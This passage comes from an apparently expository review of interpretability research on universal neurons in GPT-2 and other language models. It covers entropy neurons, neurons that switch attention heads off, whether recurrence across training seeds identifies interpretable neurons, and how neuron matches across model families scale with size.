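Counterintuitively, a suppression neuron that lowers the scores of years fires much more often when the next token is a year than when it is not. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it fires when a year is plausible but not certain, and so corrects the model's overconfidence.

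Suppressing the prediction of a year can lower the average loss even when a year usually follows. Suppose that in some set of contexts the model gives years a total probability of 0.9, but a year follows only 70 percent of the time. Lowering the probability to 0.7 increases the loss by 0.25 when a year follows and reduces it by 1.10 when one doesn't, so the average loss falls by 0.15.

The team also found several prediction and suppression neurons for the same set of tokens. They take this as evidence that the model combines many imperfect estimates into a better one, which is also the ensemble explanation for near-duplicates. Geva and others had proposed that MLP layers build a prediction by promoting concepts. The team's account adds that suppression also seems to matter in the late layers.

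### The entropy neuron

Most of the neurons with the largest norms in GPT-2 medium only mark the beginning-of-sequence token. Gurnee and colleagues found that the neuron with the 15th-largest norm, L23.945 (neuron 945 in layer 23, the last layer), is unusual. Of all the neurons in the model, it had the lowest variance in its effect on the logits.

A neuron in the last layer can affect only the current prediction. If it changes every logit by the same amount, it has no direct effect on the probabilities, because softmax, the function that converts logits into probabilities, depends only on the differences between logits. So L23.945 appeared to do almost nothing, even though its weights had remained large under weight decay.

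The explanation involves LayerNorm, the normalizing step. Before the unembedding, the final LayerNorm subtracts the mean from the residual stream vector and divides the result by its standard deviation. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the vector after the mean has gone, and let $\mathbf{u}$ be what the neuron adds to it. If the unembedding hardly reacts to $\mathbf{u}$, the only important change is in the divisor, and the new logits $\mathbf{z}'$ are a scaled version of the old logits $\mathbf{z}$:

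$$\mathbf{z}' \approx \frac{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{u}\rVert}\,\mathbf{z}$$

When the neuron makes the vector longer, all logits shrink by the same factor. Their order stays the same, but the probabilities become more even. For example, two tokens whose logits differ by 2 have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 if there are no other candidates. If the vector doubles in length, the difference falls to 1 and the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27. The entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread, rises from 0.37 to 0.58. Raising a language model's temperature setting has the same effect.

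This also explains why such a neuron needs large weights. The new length follows from

$$\lVert\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{u}\rVert^2 = \lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2 + 2\,\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{u} + \lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert^2.$$

If $\mathbf{u}$ is perpendicular to $\mathbf{x}$ and a tenth as long, adding it to $\mathbf{x}$ lengthens $\mathbf{x}$ by only 0.5 percent. To lengthen $\mathbf{x}$ by 10 percent, a perpendicular $\mathbf{u}$ has to be 46 percent as long as $\mathbf{x}$.

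To test the idea, Gurnee's team fixed the activation of neuron L23.945 at a series of values. They did the same for 20 random neurons from the last two layers, excluding those with especially large norms or small effects on the logits. Higher activations of L23.945 greatly increased the LayerNorm divisor and the entropy but hardly changed the rank of the correct token. The loss rose or fell depending on whether the model had been too confident or not confident enough.

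They also found a neuron with the opposite effect, L22.2882, one layer earlier. Its output vector points almost opposite to that of L23.945 (cosine −0.886), and raising its activation reduced both the divisor and the entropy. By the equation above, a neuron can shorten the vector only if $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{u}$ is negative, so the residual stream must already have a component opposite to the direction L22.2882 writes. This fits the team's suggestion that the model maintains one or more directions for its general uncertainty. GPT-2 small has a similar pair with a stronger effect.

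These experiments show what the neurons can do when someone sets their activations, which may differ from what they do on ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and saw cases where a higher activation of L23.945 reduced the entropy.

Neurons L23.945 and L22.2882 were not found through cross-seed correlation. Both were chosen within a single model, L23.945 for its large norm and small effect on the logits, and L22.2882 because its direction is opposite to that of L23.945. No excess correlation is reported for either, so both may fall below the cutoff for a universal neuron. Evidence that entropy neurons recur therefore has to come from finding neurons with the same role in other models.

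### Entropy neurons in other models

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, looked for entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, and found them in most of these models. To measure how much of the neurons' effect goes through LayerNorm, they mean-ablated single neurons and recorded the change in loss, first letting the LayerNorm divisor adjust and then holding it fixed. The two results hardly differed for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it.

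They then explained how a neuron with a large norm can have so little direct effect. The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 small has about 12 directions, out of 768, that barely influence any logit. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions, which the team calls an effective null space. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* suggests in its appendices that dropout may lead the model to give up this capacity, because the smallest directions had less influence in a Pythia-160M trained with dropout than in one trained without it.

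LayerNorm accounts for roughly 80 percent of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma.

Stolfo and colleagues also studied how one entropy neuron in GPT-2 small affects the loss on ordinary text, which the fixed-activation experiments had not shown. The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one passage, the model predicted "Mesotherapy", but the writer had misspelled the word. The neuron fired just before the error and reduced the resulting loss.

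The neuron's effect was largest on repeated text. When the researchers gave the model a sequence of 100 tokens twice in a row, the model became very confident on the second pass. Capping the neuron's activation at its first-pass average reduced the entropy on the second pass by up to 70 percent, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. Its activation depends on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. When the researchers disabled three of these heads, the neuron's activation stayed close to its first-pass level.

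The same study describes token frequency neurons, which change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. They move the prediction toward or away from the overall token frequencies, which is another way to adjust confidence. One such neuron in Pythia 410M moves the prediction closer to these frequencies by suppressing common tokens. This works because the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

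Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues tested the mechanism by removing LayerNorm (*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, 2025). They replaced its divisor with a fixed number, one layer at a time, and trained the model a little further after each step. Mean ablation of each of the three strongest entropy neurons increased the loss in the original GPT-2 medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm.

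That result is almost mathematically guaranteed, because a neuron that writes in directions to which the unembedding is insensitive can't change the logits once the LayerNorm divisor is fixed. It confirms that the neurons weren't affecting the output by another route. A control model that received the same amount of extra training but kept LayerNorm also showed a weaker effect than the original, so the extra training alone reduced the neurons' influence.

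Without LayerNorm, GPT-2 medium was overconfident, and the average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Losing the entropy neurons probably contributed, though Baroni and colleagues think the change is too large for that to be the only cause. The model still predicted text almost as well as the control, with a loss of 2.76 against 2.74 on OpenWebText. So either entropy neurons improve GPT-2's predictions only modestly, or other parts of the model can largely make up for losing them.

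*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested the hypothesis that entropy neurons hold back copying from the prompt. It gave models false statements such as "Paris is the capital of Italy" and then asked them to complete the same sentence. In Phi-1.5, ablating 12 entropy neurons slightly increased copying. Of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's own knowledge, 2.5 percent changed to the false statement, compared with 0.3 percent after ablating random neurons. Of the answers that had followed the model's own knowledge, 0.4 percent changed to the false statement, compared with 0.2 percent after ablating random neurons.

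They also found that the entropy neurons of Llama-3-8B have lower norms than other neurons in the same layer. A search that starts from neurons with large weights, as the original did, would miss them.

*INTRYGUE* (2026) reports that ablating 30 entropy neurons consistently reduced the entropy of models' answers to questions about a text, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer had almost no effect. However, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that base models and versions given further training have mostly the same entropy neurons, so these neurons can't explain why the two differ in confidence.

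### Neurons that switch attention heads off

Some neurons act on attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. A head's attention over the tokens must add up to 1, so it can't attend to nothing. Heads often put nearly all their attention on the beginning-of-sequence token instead, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this effectively turns the head off.

Let $a$ be the share of attention on that token. The head's output is then

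$$\mathbf{o} = a\,\mathbf{o}_{\text{BOS}} + (1-a)\,\mathbf{o}_{\text{rest}},$$

where $\mathbf{o}_{\text{BOS}}$ is what the head writes if it attends only to the beginning-of-sequence token, and $\mathbf{o}_{\text{rest}}$ is the weighted average for all other tokens. The first vector is the same in every context, so it says nothing about the text. It is also small. In the median head of GPT-2 medium, its norm is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. If $a$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the part of the output that depends on the text shrinks to a fifth of its former size, while the other tokens keep their relative shares.

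A neuron can cause this by writing in a direction that makes the head attend to the first token. A head multiplies the residual stream at the current position by a matrix $\mathbf{W}_Q$ to get a query, then compares the query with a key vector for each earlier token. The team therefore scores each pair of neuron and head by

$$h = \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^T\,\mathbf{W}_Q^T\,\mathbf{k}_{\text{BOS}},$$

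with $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ scaled to length one and $\mathbf{k}_{\text{BOS}}$ as the key of the beginning-of-sequence token. A positive score means that the neuron should turn the head down, and a negative score means that it should turn the head up.

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" tests L4.3594, the layer 4 neuron with the highest score for head 0 of layer 5. The test uses path ablation, which deletes the neuron's contribution from that head's input and leaves everything else in place. Where the neuron had been active, this deletion reduced the head's attention to the first token and increased the size of the head's output, as the score predicted. The paper gives five more examples in later layers, three of which share a head.

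The team found these neurons from the weights of a single model, without correlating neurons across seeds. The team didn't show that a model trained from another seed has the same neurons, or even the same number of them. The evidence that they recur is therefore weaker than for entropy neurons, which other researchers have since found in several model families.

Gurnee and colleagues infer from these neurons that a feature may be hard to describe because it controls something inside the model rather than representing anything in the text. Someone who read only the passages that activate L4.3594 might find no common theme and conclude that the neuron is polysemantic, although its effect on the head is simple.

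## Does recurrence across seeds pick out interpretable neurons?

Gurnee and colleagues searched for universal neurons because they expected these neurons to be monosemantic. They state this only as a hypothesis in the January 2024 preprint, but add two short arguments for it in an appendix to the journal version.

The first argument starts from a feature's importance, meaning how much it helps a model lower its loss:

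1. An important feature gets a neuron of its own.
2. Models that train on the same data have the same important features.
3. Neurons that recur across such models therefore tend to represent one important feature each.

Steps 1 and 2 give a reason to expect dedicated neurons to recur. They don't show that recurring neurons are dedicated, because polysemantic neurons might recur too. The second argument deals with that possibility:

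1. A polysemantic neuron responds to $k$ unrelated features.
2. Unrelated features are all about equally likely to end up in a given neuron.
3. Two neurons match only if they respond to the same $k$ features.
4. A match is therefore extremely unlikely when $k$ is large and much more likely when $k$ is 1.

Gurnee and colleagues state the second step as an assumption and leave the third implicit. Both arguments are about monosemantic neurons, and a monosemantic neuron isn't always interpretable. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. If it discovered an important chemical structure, people might not understand the feature at first, even if a single neuron represented it.

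### Do important features get their own neuron?

The evidence for the first step comes from very small networks that *Toy Models of Superposition* trained on artificial data. In one experiment, a network with 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 input features. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before, and the researchers varied how often the features were present.

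| Share of inputs with a given feature | Neurons in the trained network |
|---|---|
| 30% | All monosemantic |
| 10% | A few slightly polysemantic |
| 3% | A small number highly polysemantic, for unimportant features |
| 1% | More polysemantic neurons |
| 0.1% | All highly polysemantic |

In the middle of this range, the most important features tended to have their own neurons, as the first argument requires. When each feature was present in only one input in a thousand, even the most important features shared neurons.

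Many features of text are much rarer than that. Language models store facts about people who probably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens, according to the same work. But all the features in a given toy network were equally rare, while features of text vary in frequency. A common feature affects the loss on more tokens, so the important features in a language model should tend to be common. Important features are the most likely to get their own neurons in the toy networks, so the mixture of frequencies in text helps Gurnee and colleagues' case.

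Gurnee and colleagues found both kinds of neuron in real models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which fits the middle of the toy range. Their finding doesn't show that importance decides which features get their own neurons, because no one has an independent measure of how important each feature is to a language model. *Toy Models of Superposition* also says it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

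The second step, that models share their important features, is true by construction in the toy experiments, because the researchers set each feature's importance in advance. In a language model, a feature's value also depends on what the rest of the model already computes. If two features overlap, one training run could therefore dedicate a neuron to the first and another run to the second. The step is plausible for very useful features, such as those for common words, but less certain for the rest.

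The first argument also risks being circular. *Toy Models of Superposition* uses a definition of a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. Under that definition, it is not a discovery that features have their own neurons in many models. The argument is testable only if we can identify features and their importance without looking at which neurons recur.

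### The odds of a shared bundle

A simple calculation shows how the second argument works. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely features and every neuron responds to exactly $k$ of them, chosen at random. For one neuron in a GPT-2 medium model, the expected number of neurons in another model with exactly the same set is

$$\frac{98{,}304}{\binom{10{,}000}{k}}$$

| Features per neuron ($k$) | Possible sets | Expected matches for one neuron |
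|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 50 million | 0.002 |
| 3 | 167 billion | 0.0000006 |

At a chance of 0.002 per neuron, two models made up entirely of two-feature neurons would have about 193 exact matches by luck, because there are so many neurons. But a neuron normally counts as universal only if it has a good match in each of four other models. The expected number of two-feature neurons that have one in all four is about 0.0000015.

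The figure of 10,000 features is invented, and superposition suggests that the true number is larger than the number of neurons. With a million features, a two-feature neuron would have 0.0000002 expected matches and a one-feature neuron only 0.1, so most monosemantic neurons would have no match either. Random assignment therefore can't explain why neurons recur at all. Explaining that requires the first argument's claim that different runs give neurons to the same features.

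The calculation also depends on all features being equally likely to appear in a given neuron. If two features are each ten times as likely as average to appear, the expected number of matches for a neuron that combines them rises from 0.002 to 0.2. Such differences probably exist, since Gurnee and colleagues found 105 universal neurons for the beginning-of-sequence token alone.

### Are features bundled at random?

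Training might also favor certain combinations of features. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives evidence that the groupings aren't random. When small networks had to fit four features into two dimensions, they put features that always occurred together at right angles, so that they didn't interfere, and features that never occurred together in opposite directions along the same line. Sharing a line does little harm in that case, because the two features are never present at once. The paper also considers the idea behind the second argument, that researchers could detect polysemantic neurons by comparing models if the groupings were random.

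If the same pressure operates in language models, two models trained on the same text could combine the same features in one neuron, since the patterns of co-occurrence are the same. But the toy networks in this experiment had no nonlinearity in the hidden layer, so one coordinate could represent one feature with positive values and another with negative values. A GPT-2 neuron can't do that, because GELU removes almost all of the negative values. The experiment shows that co-occurrence can shape superposition, but not which features would share a GPT-2 neuron.

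Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, looked for structure shared by Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a larger set of units, called latents, with only a few active at a time. Each latent corresponds to a direction in the layer, and researchers often treat it as a feature. Gong and colleagues found many pairs of features with unrelated meanings whose directions overlapped in both models. One pair was locations and data types in programming languages. They conclude that polysemanticity isn't purely due to chance.

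This is only indirect evidence against random bundling, because two directions can overlap without any single neuron responding strongly to both features. An autoencoder with 32,768 latents also has about 537 million possible pairs in each layer, so some pairs would overlap in both models by chance. Gong and colleagues tested whether the shared patterns also affected larger models, and the results were clear for some types of feature and weak for others.

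To undermine the second argument, training would have to leave each feature with very few likely partners for sharing a neuron. Suppose that each of the 10,000 features can share a neuron with only ten others. There are then 50,000 possible pairs instead of 50 million, and a two-feature neuron has about two expected matches in every other model, so polysemantic neurons would recur routinely. If each feature has 1,000 possible partners, the expected number of matches falls to 0.02, and the expected number of two-feature neurons in the whole model that match in all four others is only about 0.015. A mild preference for some combinations is therefore not enough, and Gong and colleagues report nothing that implies a restriction as tight as the argument's failure would require.

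### Matches that cover only part of a response

The third step, that two neurons match only if they respond to the same features, has a more serious problem. Two neurons can have high excess correlation even if their features only partly overlap. As an earlier example showed, two neurons that share a trigger can still correlate at 0.91 when each also has a second trigger that the other lacks.

The toy networks suggest that such neurons may be common. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes many neurons that have a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for one or more secondary features. The strongest activations of such a neuron come almost entirely from the primary feature, while the weaker ones come from a mixture. The paper also notes that researchers had already seen this pattern in language models, where many neurons look interpretable until someone examines their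 weaker activations.

Suppose a neuron has a primary feature and five secondary features, each present on 1 percent of tokens and independent of the others. The secondary features activate the neuron a quarter as strongly as the primary one. If a neuron in another model has the same primary feature but five different secondary ones, the two correlate at

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + 5 \times (1/4)^2} \approx 0.76$$

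The pair would pass with any baseline below 0.26, even though about five-sixths of each neuron's activations come from features the other neuron doesn't share. The tests that Gurnee and colleagues used to describe neurons wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a label for the primary feature would account for 76 percent of the variance, which looks like a good description.

However, a neuron can't pass the filter this way if its features are equally strong. Two neurons that each have two equally strong features and share one of them correlate at 0.5, and subtracting any positive baseline puts them below the cutoff. Gurnee and colleagues also recognize that matches may be partial, since one of their explanations for near-duplicate neurons is that they agree on common features and differ on rarer ones. Their measure therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the appendix draws, which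 is that a universal neuron probably has one dominant feature but may also have several minor ones.

Researchers could easily check how often this happens by identifying the main trigger for each matched pair, removing the tokens that contain it, and computing the correlation again. A correlation near zero would mean that the neurons share only their main feature, or that they have no other. If the correlation stayed high and the remaining tokens had nothing in common with the main trigger, the two models would have bundled the same unrelated features.

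### Precision and recall

The claim that recurrence identifies interpretable neurons can mean that most universal neurons are interpretable (high precision) or that most interpretable neurons are universal (high recall). The first argument in the appendix mainly supports high recall, and the second supports high precision.

Someone who wants a list of neurons worth studying needs precision. Gurnee and colleagues also suggest in their introduction that universal neurons might give an approximate count of the independently meaningful neurons in a model. Recall matters for this more ambitious use, because the count will be far too low if most interpretable neurons don't recur.

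The study gives reasonable evidence for precision, meaning that universal neurons tend to be interpretable. Gurnee and colleagues inspected many universal neurons by hand and sorted them into families. In the abstract, they write that these neurons "usually" have clear interpretations, and in the conclusion that they are "often" interpretable. The most systematic result is that almost all universal neurons in the later layers predict, suppress or partition sets of tokens. But this classification relies partly on kurtosis, which doesn't measure whether the affected tokens are related.

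Gurnee and colleagues report no blind comparison in which people rated universal and non-universal neurons without knowing which were which. A person who looks at a neuron's strongest activations expecting a pattern will often find one, so we need to know how many non-universal neurons would pass the same inspection. The several hundred automatic tests have a similar weakness, because with that many labels some neurons will fit one by chance.

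A blind comparison could be small. If raters could describe 80 of 100 universal neurons and 50 of 100 others from the same layers, the difference of 30 percentage points would be almost five times its standard error of about 6.4 points. A second control group of non-universal neurons that fire about as rarely as the universal ones would show whether recurrence helps predict interpretability beyond what rare firing already predicts.

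The study gives almost no evidence about recall, because its search for neuron families starts from neurons that have already passed the filter. Gurnee and colleagues also describe some neurons they found by looking at weights, such as the entropy neurons, as universal. But they don't give excess correlations for these neurons, so they can't be used to estimate how many interpretable neurons the filter misses.

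Recall could be low even if precision is high, because so few neurons are universal. GPT-2 medium has 1,253 universal neurons and 97,051 others. If 80 percent of the universal neurons are interpretable, recall depends on the unknown share of the others that are interpretable too:

| Share of non-universal neurons that are interpretable | Interpretable neurons the filter misses | Recall |
|---|---|---|
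| 1% | 971 | 51% |
| 5% | 4,853 | 17% |
| 20% | 19,410 | 5% |

The filter would find most of the interpretable neurons only if barely 1 percent of the neurons it excludes were interpretable. That is possible, since *Toy Models of Superposition* remarks that neurons with one clean feature seem to be rare in large language models. But the cutoff of 0.5 excludes many neurons that match only slightly less well than those it keeps, and it would be surprising if nearly all of them were uninterpretable.

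### What automatic explanation scores show

The closest study to the missing comparison uses sparse autoencoder latents instead of neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the sixth MLP layer of a single Pythia-160M model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the autoencoder's random seed. They paired the latents of two autoencoders one to one, once by input weights and once by output weights, to maximize the average similarity between paired weight vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

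Two autoencoders trained from different seeds shared only 42 percent of their latents. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of latents still appeared in just one autoencoder. In Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoders had 131,000 latents, the overlap between two seeds was 30 percent.

Paulo and Belrose then used a language model to write an explanation of each latent, and scored how well the explanation separated 100 passages that activated the latent from 100 that didn't. The average score was 0.72, and half the latents scored between 0.62 and 0.80.

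Latents that recurred under more seeds had higher scores on average, which supports the idea that recurrent units are easier to interpret. But many latents found under only one seed also scored well, and a filter based on recurrence would discard them. For example, one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases scored 0.865, although the latent it was paired with in the other autoencoder pointed in an almost unrelated direction (cosine similarity 0.10).

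The result therefore supports the precision of recurrence as a test for interpretability and counts against its recall, but it may not carry over to neurons. Training a sparse autoencoder pushes every latent to activate rarely, which should make even the unshared ones easier to interpret than an average neuron. The seeds also changed only the autoencoder and not the language model, so a latent can be missing from one autoencoder even though the model still represents the feature. The latents that fired least often also tended to be unshared, so frequency could explain part of the difference in scores.

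Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* how such latents can go missing. They found that unstable latents, which don't reappear under a new seed, are concentrated in low-dimensional subspaces that do reappear. Different autoencoders seem to divide the same region of activation space in different ways. Each unstable latent had little effect on the model by itself, but as a group the unstable latents weren't just noise. If neurons behave similarly, a neuron with no counterpart in another model may still belong to a group that the other model has in a different arrangement.

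Explanation scores are also an imperfect test of interpretability, because a latent can apparently score well by following a simple pattern in the text, even if the model has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compared autoencoders trained on ordinary language models with autoencoders trained on models with random weights. The two groups' scores were much closer to each other than to those of a control designed to score at chance. Recurrence has an advantage here, because Dravid and colleagues found very few matching neurons between untrained language models. The best comparison of universal and non-universal neurons would therefore combine explanation scores with a test of what each neuron does in the model.

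The nearest evidence about neurons themselves comes from image models. Dravid and colleagues used a vision-language model to assess neurons, and it rated more of the recurring ones as monosemantic.

### The cost of the filter and cheaper substitutes

Recurrence is attractive as a tool because it needs no labels. A researcher doesn't have to choose concepts to look for in advance, as the classifiers in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* require, or train an autoencoder. It does require several trained models, and Gurnee and colleagues cite the expense of training large models from different seeds as a reason for studying small ones. Researchers can avoid that expense by comparing existing public models, as Dravid and colleagues did, but those models differ in more than their seeds.

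Even when the models are already available, the comparison takes a lot of computation. For GPT-2 medium, each of the four searches takes about $10^{18}$ multiplications, and each needs a second search of the same size for the rotated baseline, for a total of about $8 \times 10^{18}$. Ranking neurons by the kurtosis of their pre-activations requires only a single run of one model over the same 100 million tokens. At roughly one multiplication per parameter per token, that run takes $3.6 \times 10^{16}$ multiplications, about 200 times fewer. Ranking neurons by weight norm requires no text.

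Universal neurons tend to have high kurtosis and large weights, so these rankings should find some of the same neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) gives some evidence on whether ranking by kurtosis finds interpretable ones, again from autoencoder latents. It used GPT-4 to explain each latent from five passages that strongly activated it, then GPT-3.5 to predict from that explanation how the latent would activate on other passages. The latent's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

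Kurtosis was only weakly related to this score. The correlation is 0.24 in the paper's text and 0.15 in its table, so kurtosis accounts for between 2 and 6 percent of the variation in scores. The figures for skew are 0.19 and 0.20. On this evidence, kurtosis is a poor predictor of how interpretable any one latent is, though the relation might be stronger among neurons, which probably vary more in how many features they mix. The same study tested independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which activations are as far from Gaussian as possible. Its directions were the most interpretable among the alternatives to autoencoders, which suggests that heavy tails are somewhat useful in searching for interpretable directions.

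*ICA Lens* (2026) offers a reason why heavy tails and good explanations go together. In all three models it studied, components with higher kurtosis depend on less of the surrounding text. They often respond to a particular token or short phrase, which is easy to see from a few examples. Components that depend on broader context are harder to explain this way, even if they represent something coherent. Ranking by kurtosis would therefore favor simple, local patterns.

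The recurrence filter may have a similar bias. It most often selects neurons that respond to single words or parts of words, and subtracting the rotated baseline probably favors neurons that fire rarely. If raters also find local patterns easier to describe, universal neurons could score well partly because they are simple. A comparison should therefore report separate results for neurons that respond to the current token and those that depend on context.

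Weight norm looks like a worse substitute than kurtosis, because the neurons with the largest norms in GPT-2 medium mostly just mark the beginning-of-sequence token. Nandan and colleagues found that removing universal neurons damages predictions, but they didn't rate how interpretable those neurons were, and a neuron can be important to the model without being easy to interpret.

A direct test would be to take the 1,253 neurons in GPT-2 medium with the highest kurtosis for their layer and count how many are universal. Two unrelated lists of that length would share about 16 neurons. If the overlap were above 1,000, the four extra models would add little to a search for interpretable neurons. If it were a few hundred, raters could compare the neurons that appear on only one of the lists. The extra models would still have a use even if the overlap were large, because kurtosis in one model can't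 be used to predict whether a particular neuron will recur in another training run.

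## Whether the pattern holds in larger models and across model families

The largest model in which Gurnee and colleagues searched for universal neurons was GPT-2 medium, where the share of neurons that were universal was less than a third of the share in GPT-2 small. They suggest that the share may fall as models grow, and cite a 2023 study by Steven Bills and others that found fewer neurons with good descriptions in larger models. They leave the question open because answering it would take larger models trained from several seeds.

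### Why GPT-2 small stands out

Size alone can't explain the results. Pythia-160M has exactly as many neurons as GPT-2 small, yet its share is almost the same as GPT-2 medium's. The two small models differ in several other ways that could matter:

- GPT-2 small learned from OpenWebText, and Pythia-160M from the Pile.
- The test text comes from the Pile, so it resembles Pythia's training data more than GPT-2's.
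- GPT-2 small had a dropout rate of 0.1, while Pythia-160M had none.
- GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so every MLP layer can read the position from the residual stream. Pythia brings position in only inside the attention layers, by rotating a quarter of the coordinates that heads use to compare tokens. Its MLP neurons may therefore have less information about position to respond to.
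- GPT-2 uses one matrix both to embed and to unembed tokens, while Pythia has two.

GPT-2 medium is like GPT-2 small in all five respects but still has the low share, so these differences can't explain the gap between the two GPT-2 models. Size likewise can't explain the gap between GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Either two separate causes happen to lower the share by about the same factor, or GPT-2 small is unusual for some reason of its own.

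The second explanation seems more likely, since it involves only one cause and GPT-2 small's weights are known to be more redundant than those of the other two models. The high share is probably not a measurement error, because Nandan and colleagues found a similar share using less text. But they used the same five models, so nobody knows whether another set of GPT-2 small runs would give the same result.

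Another possibility, raised by Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) in *From Plato to Aristotle*, is that GPT-2 medium's share is smaller because the rotated baseline grows faster with model size than the correlations do. They show that correcting for chance can reverse a size trend in a different measure, centered kernel alignment, which compares the representations of whole layers. On the LLaMA-1 models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85.

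Pythia-160M counts against this explanation too, because its baselines are distributed almost exactly like GPT-2 medium's. GPT-2 medium's larger number of mixtures should also make little difference, because the largest of 98,304 random draws from a normal distribution is typically only about 5 percent higher than the largest of 36,864.

### Matching neurons between families

The best evidence from larger models comes from Dravid and colleagues, who compared models from four families: Pythia, GPT-2, Meta's OPT and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. They paired models of similar size from different families. The smallest models had about 100 million parameters, and the largest pair was OPT-30B and Qwen2.5-32B. The models have from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons each.

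The model families split text into tokens differently, which Gurnee and colleagues had named as an obstacle to comparing them. Dravid and colleagues solve this by cutting the text only where both tokenizers have a boundary. If the first model's tokenizer splits "playground" into "play" and "ground" and the second's keeps it whole, they treat the word as one unit and average the first model's two activations.

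For each pair of models, they ran about 10 million tokens of the Pile through both and computed the Pearson correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each is the other's most correlated partner. Dravid and colleagues call these Rosetta neurons. They subtract no baseline and require no minimum correlation, which can have odd results, as these invented correlations show:

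| | Neuron B1 | Neuron B2 | Neuron B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A1 | **0.90** | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Neuron A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Neuron A3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | **0.25** |

A1 matches B1, and A3 matches B3 with a correlation of only 0.25. A2 correlates with B1 at 0.85 but has no match, because B1 correlates better with A1.

Without a minimum correlation, some matches could arise by chance. Suppose two models have $N$ neurons each and every correlation is an independent random number. A pair matches if its correlation is the highest of the $2N-1$ in its row and column of the correlation matrix, which has probability $1/(2N-1)$. There are $N^2$ pairs, so about $N/2$ would match by chance, which is half the neurons in each model.

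Real activations behave very differently. Dravid and colleagues shuffled the positions of one model's activations, so they were correlating neurons on mismatched text, and found only about 20 to 100 matches at any model size. This is probably because neurons within a model share many signals, so many of them have the same best partner in the other model, which can match only one of them. Untrained networks also produced few matches, with no steady trend as size increased. Chance therefore can't explain the growth in matches that Dravid and colleagues found in trained models.

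### More matches, but a smaller share

The number of matches follows a power law,

$$|\mathcal{R}| = c\,x^{\alpha},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of matches, $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two models, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the families. The exponent $\alpha$ is between about 0.5 and 0.7 for every combination of families. An exponent below 1 means that larger models have more matching neurons but that these make up a smaller share of the total.

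Going from 40,000 neurons to 2 million is a fiftyfold increase. With an exponent of 0.6, the number of matches grows by a factor of $50^{0.6}$, or about 10.5, and the share falls to $10.5/50$, or about a fifth of what it was.

| Exponent | Growth in matches | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.1 times | 14% |
| 0.6 | 10.5 times | 21% |
| 0.7 | 15.5 times | 31% |

The fits look very good, with $R^2$ values around 0.99, but each uses few points. The comparison of Pythia with OPT covers six model sizes, and that of Pythia with GPT-2 covers only three. A line through three points is likely to fit well if the counts rise with size, so the agreement between families is better evidence for the law than any single fit.

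Dravid and colleagues found that the number of matched neurons still grew more slowly than the total number of neurons when they counted only those that matched in two other families at once. The same was true when they relaxed the matching rule so that each neuron only had to be among the other's $k$ most correlated partners. The strict rule can leave most near-duplicates unmatched, which could explain the falling share of matched neurons, but the relaxed rule lets more of them match.

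Less training per parameter could explain part of the fall. All Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, so Pythia-12B had about 75 times fewer tokens per parameter than Pythia-160M. Nandan and colleagues found that the share of universal neurons in GPT-2 small rises during training, so the largest models might have had a higher share with more text. But the share in GPT-2 small rose only slightly after the first quarter of training, so it is hard to attribute a fivefold fall to less training per parameter.

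The same range of exponents appeared in vision models of 80 million to 5 billion parameters, except in DINOv3, where the number of matches showed no steady trend. DINOv3 is trained with an extra constraint that keeps its intermediate representations close to those from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect this changes how its neurons are organized. If so, the law depends on how a model is trained as well as its size.

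### A model of features competing for neurons

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a mathematical model that develops the idea that important features get their own neurons. It starts from five assumptions:

1. A network with $N$ neurons represents more than $N$ features, however large it is.
2. The $r$-th most important feature has an importance $w_r$ proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. Importance measures how much the loss falls when the network can read the feature cleanly.
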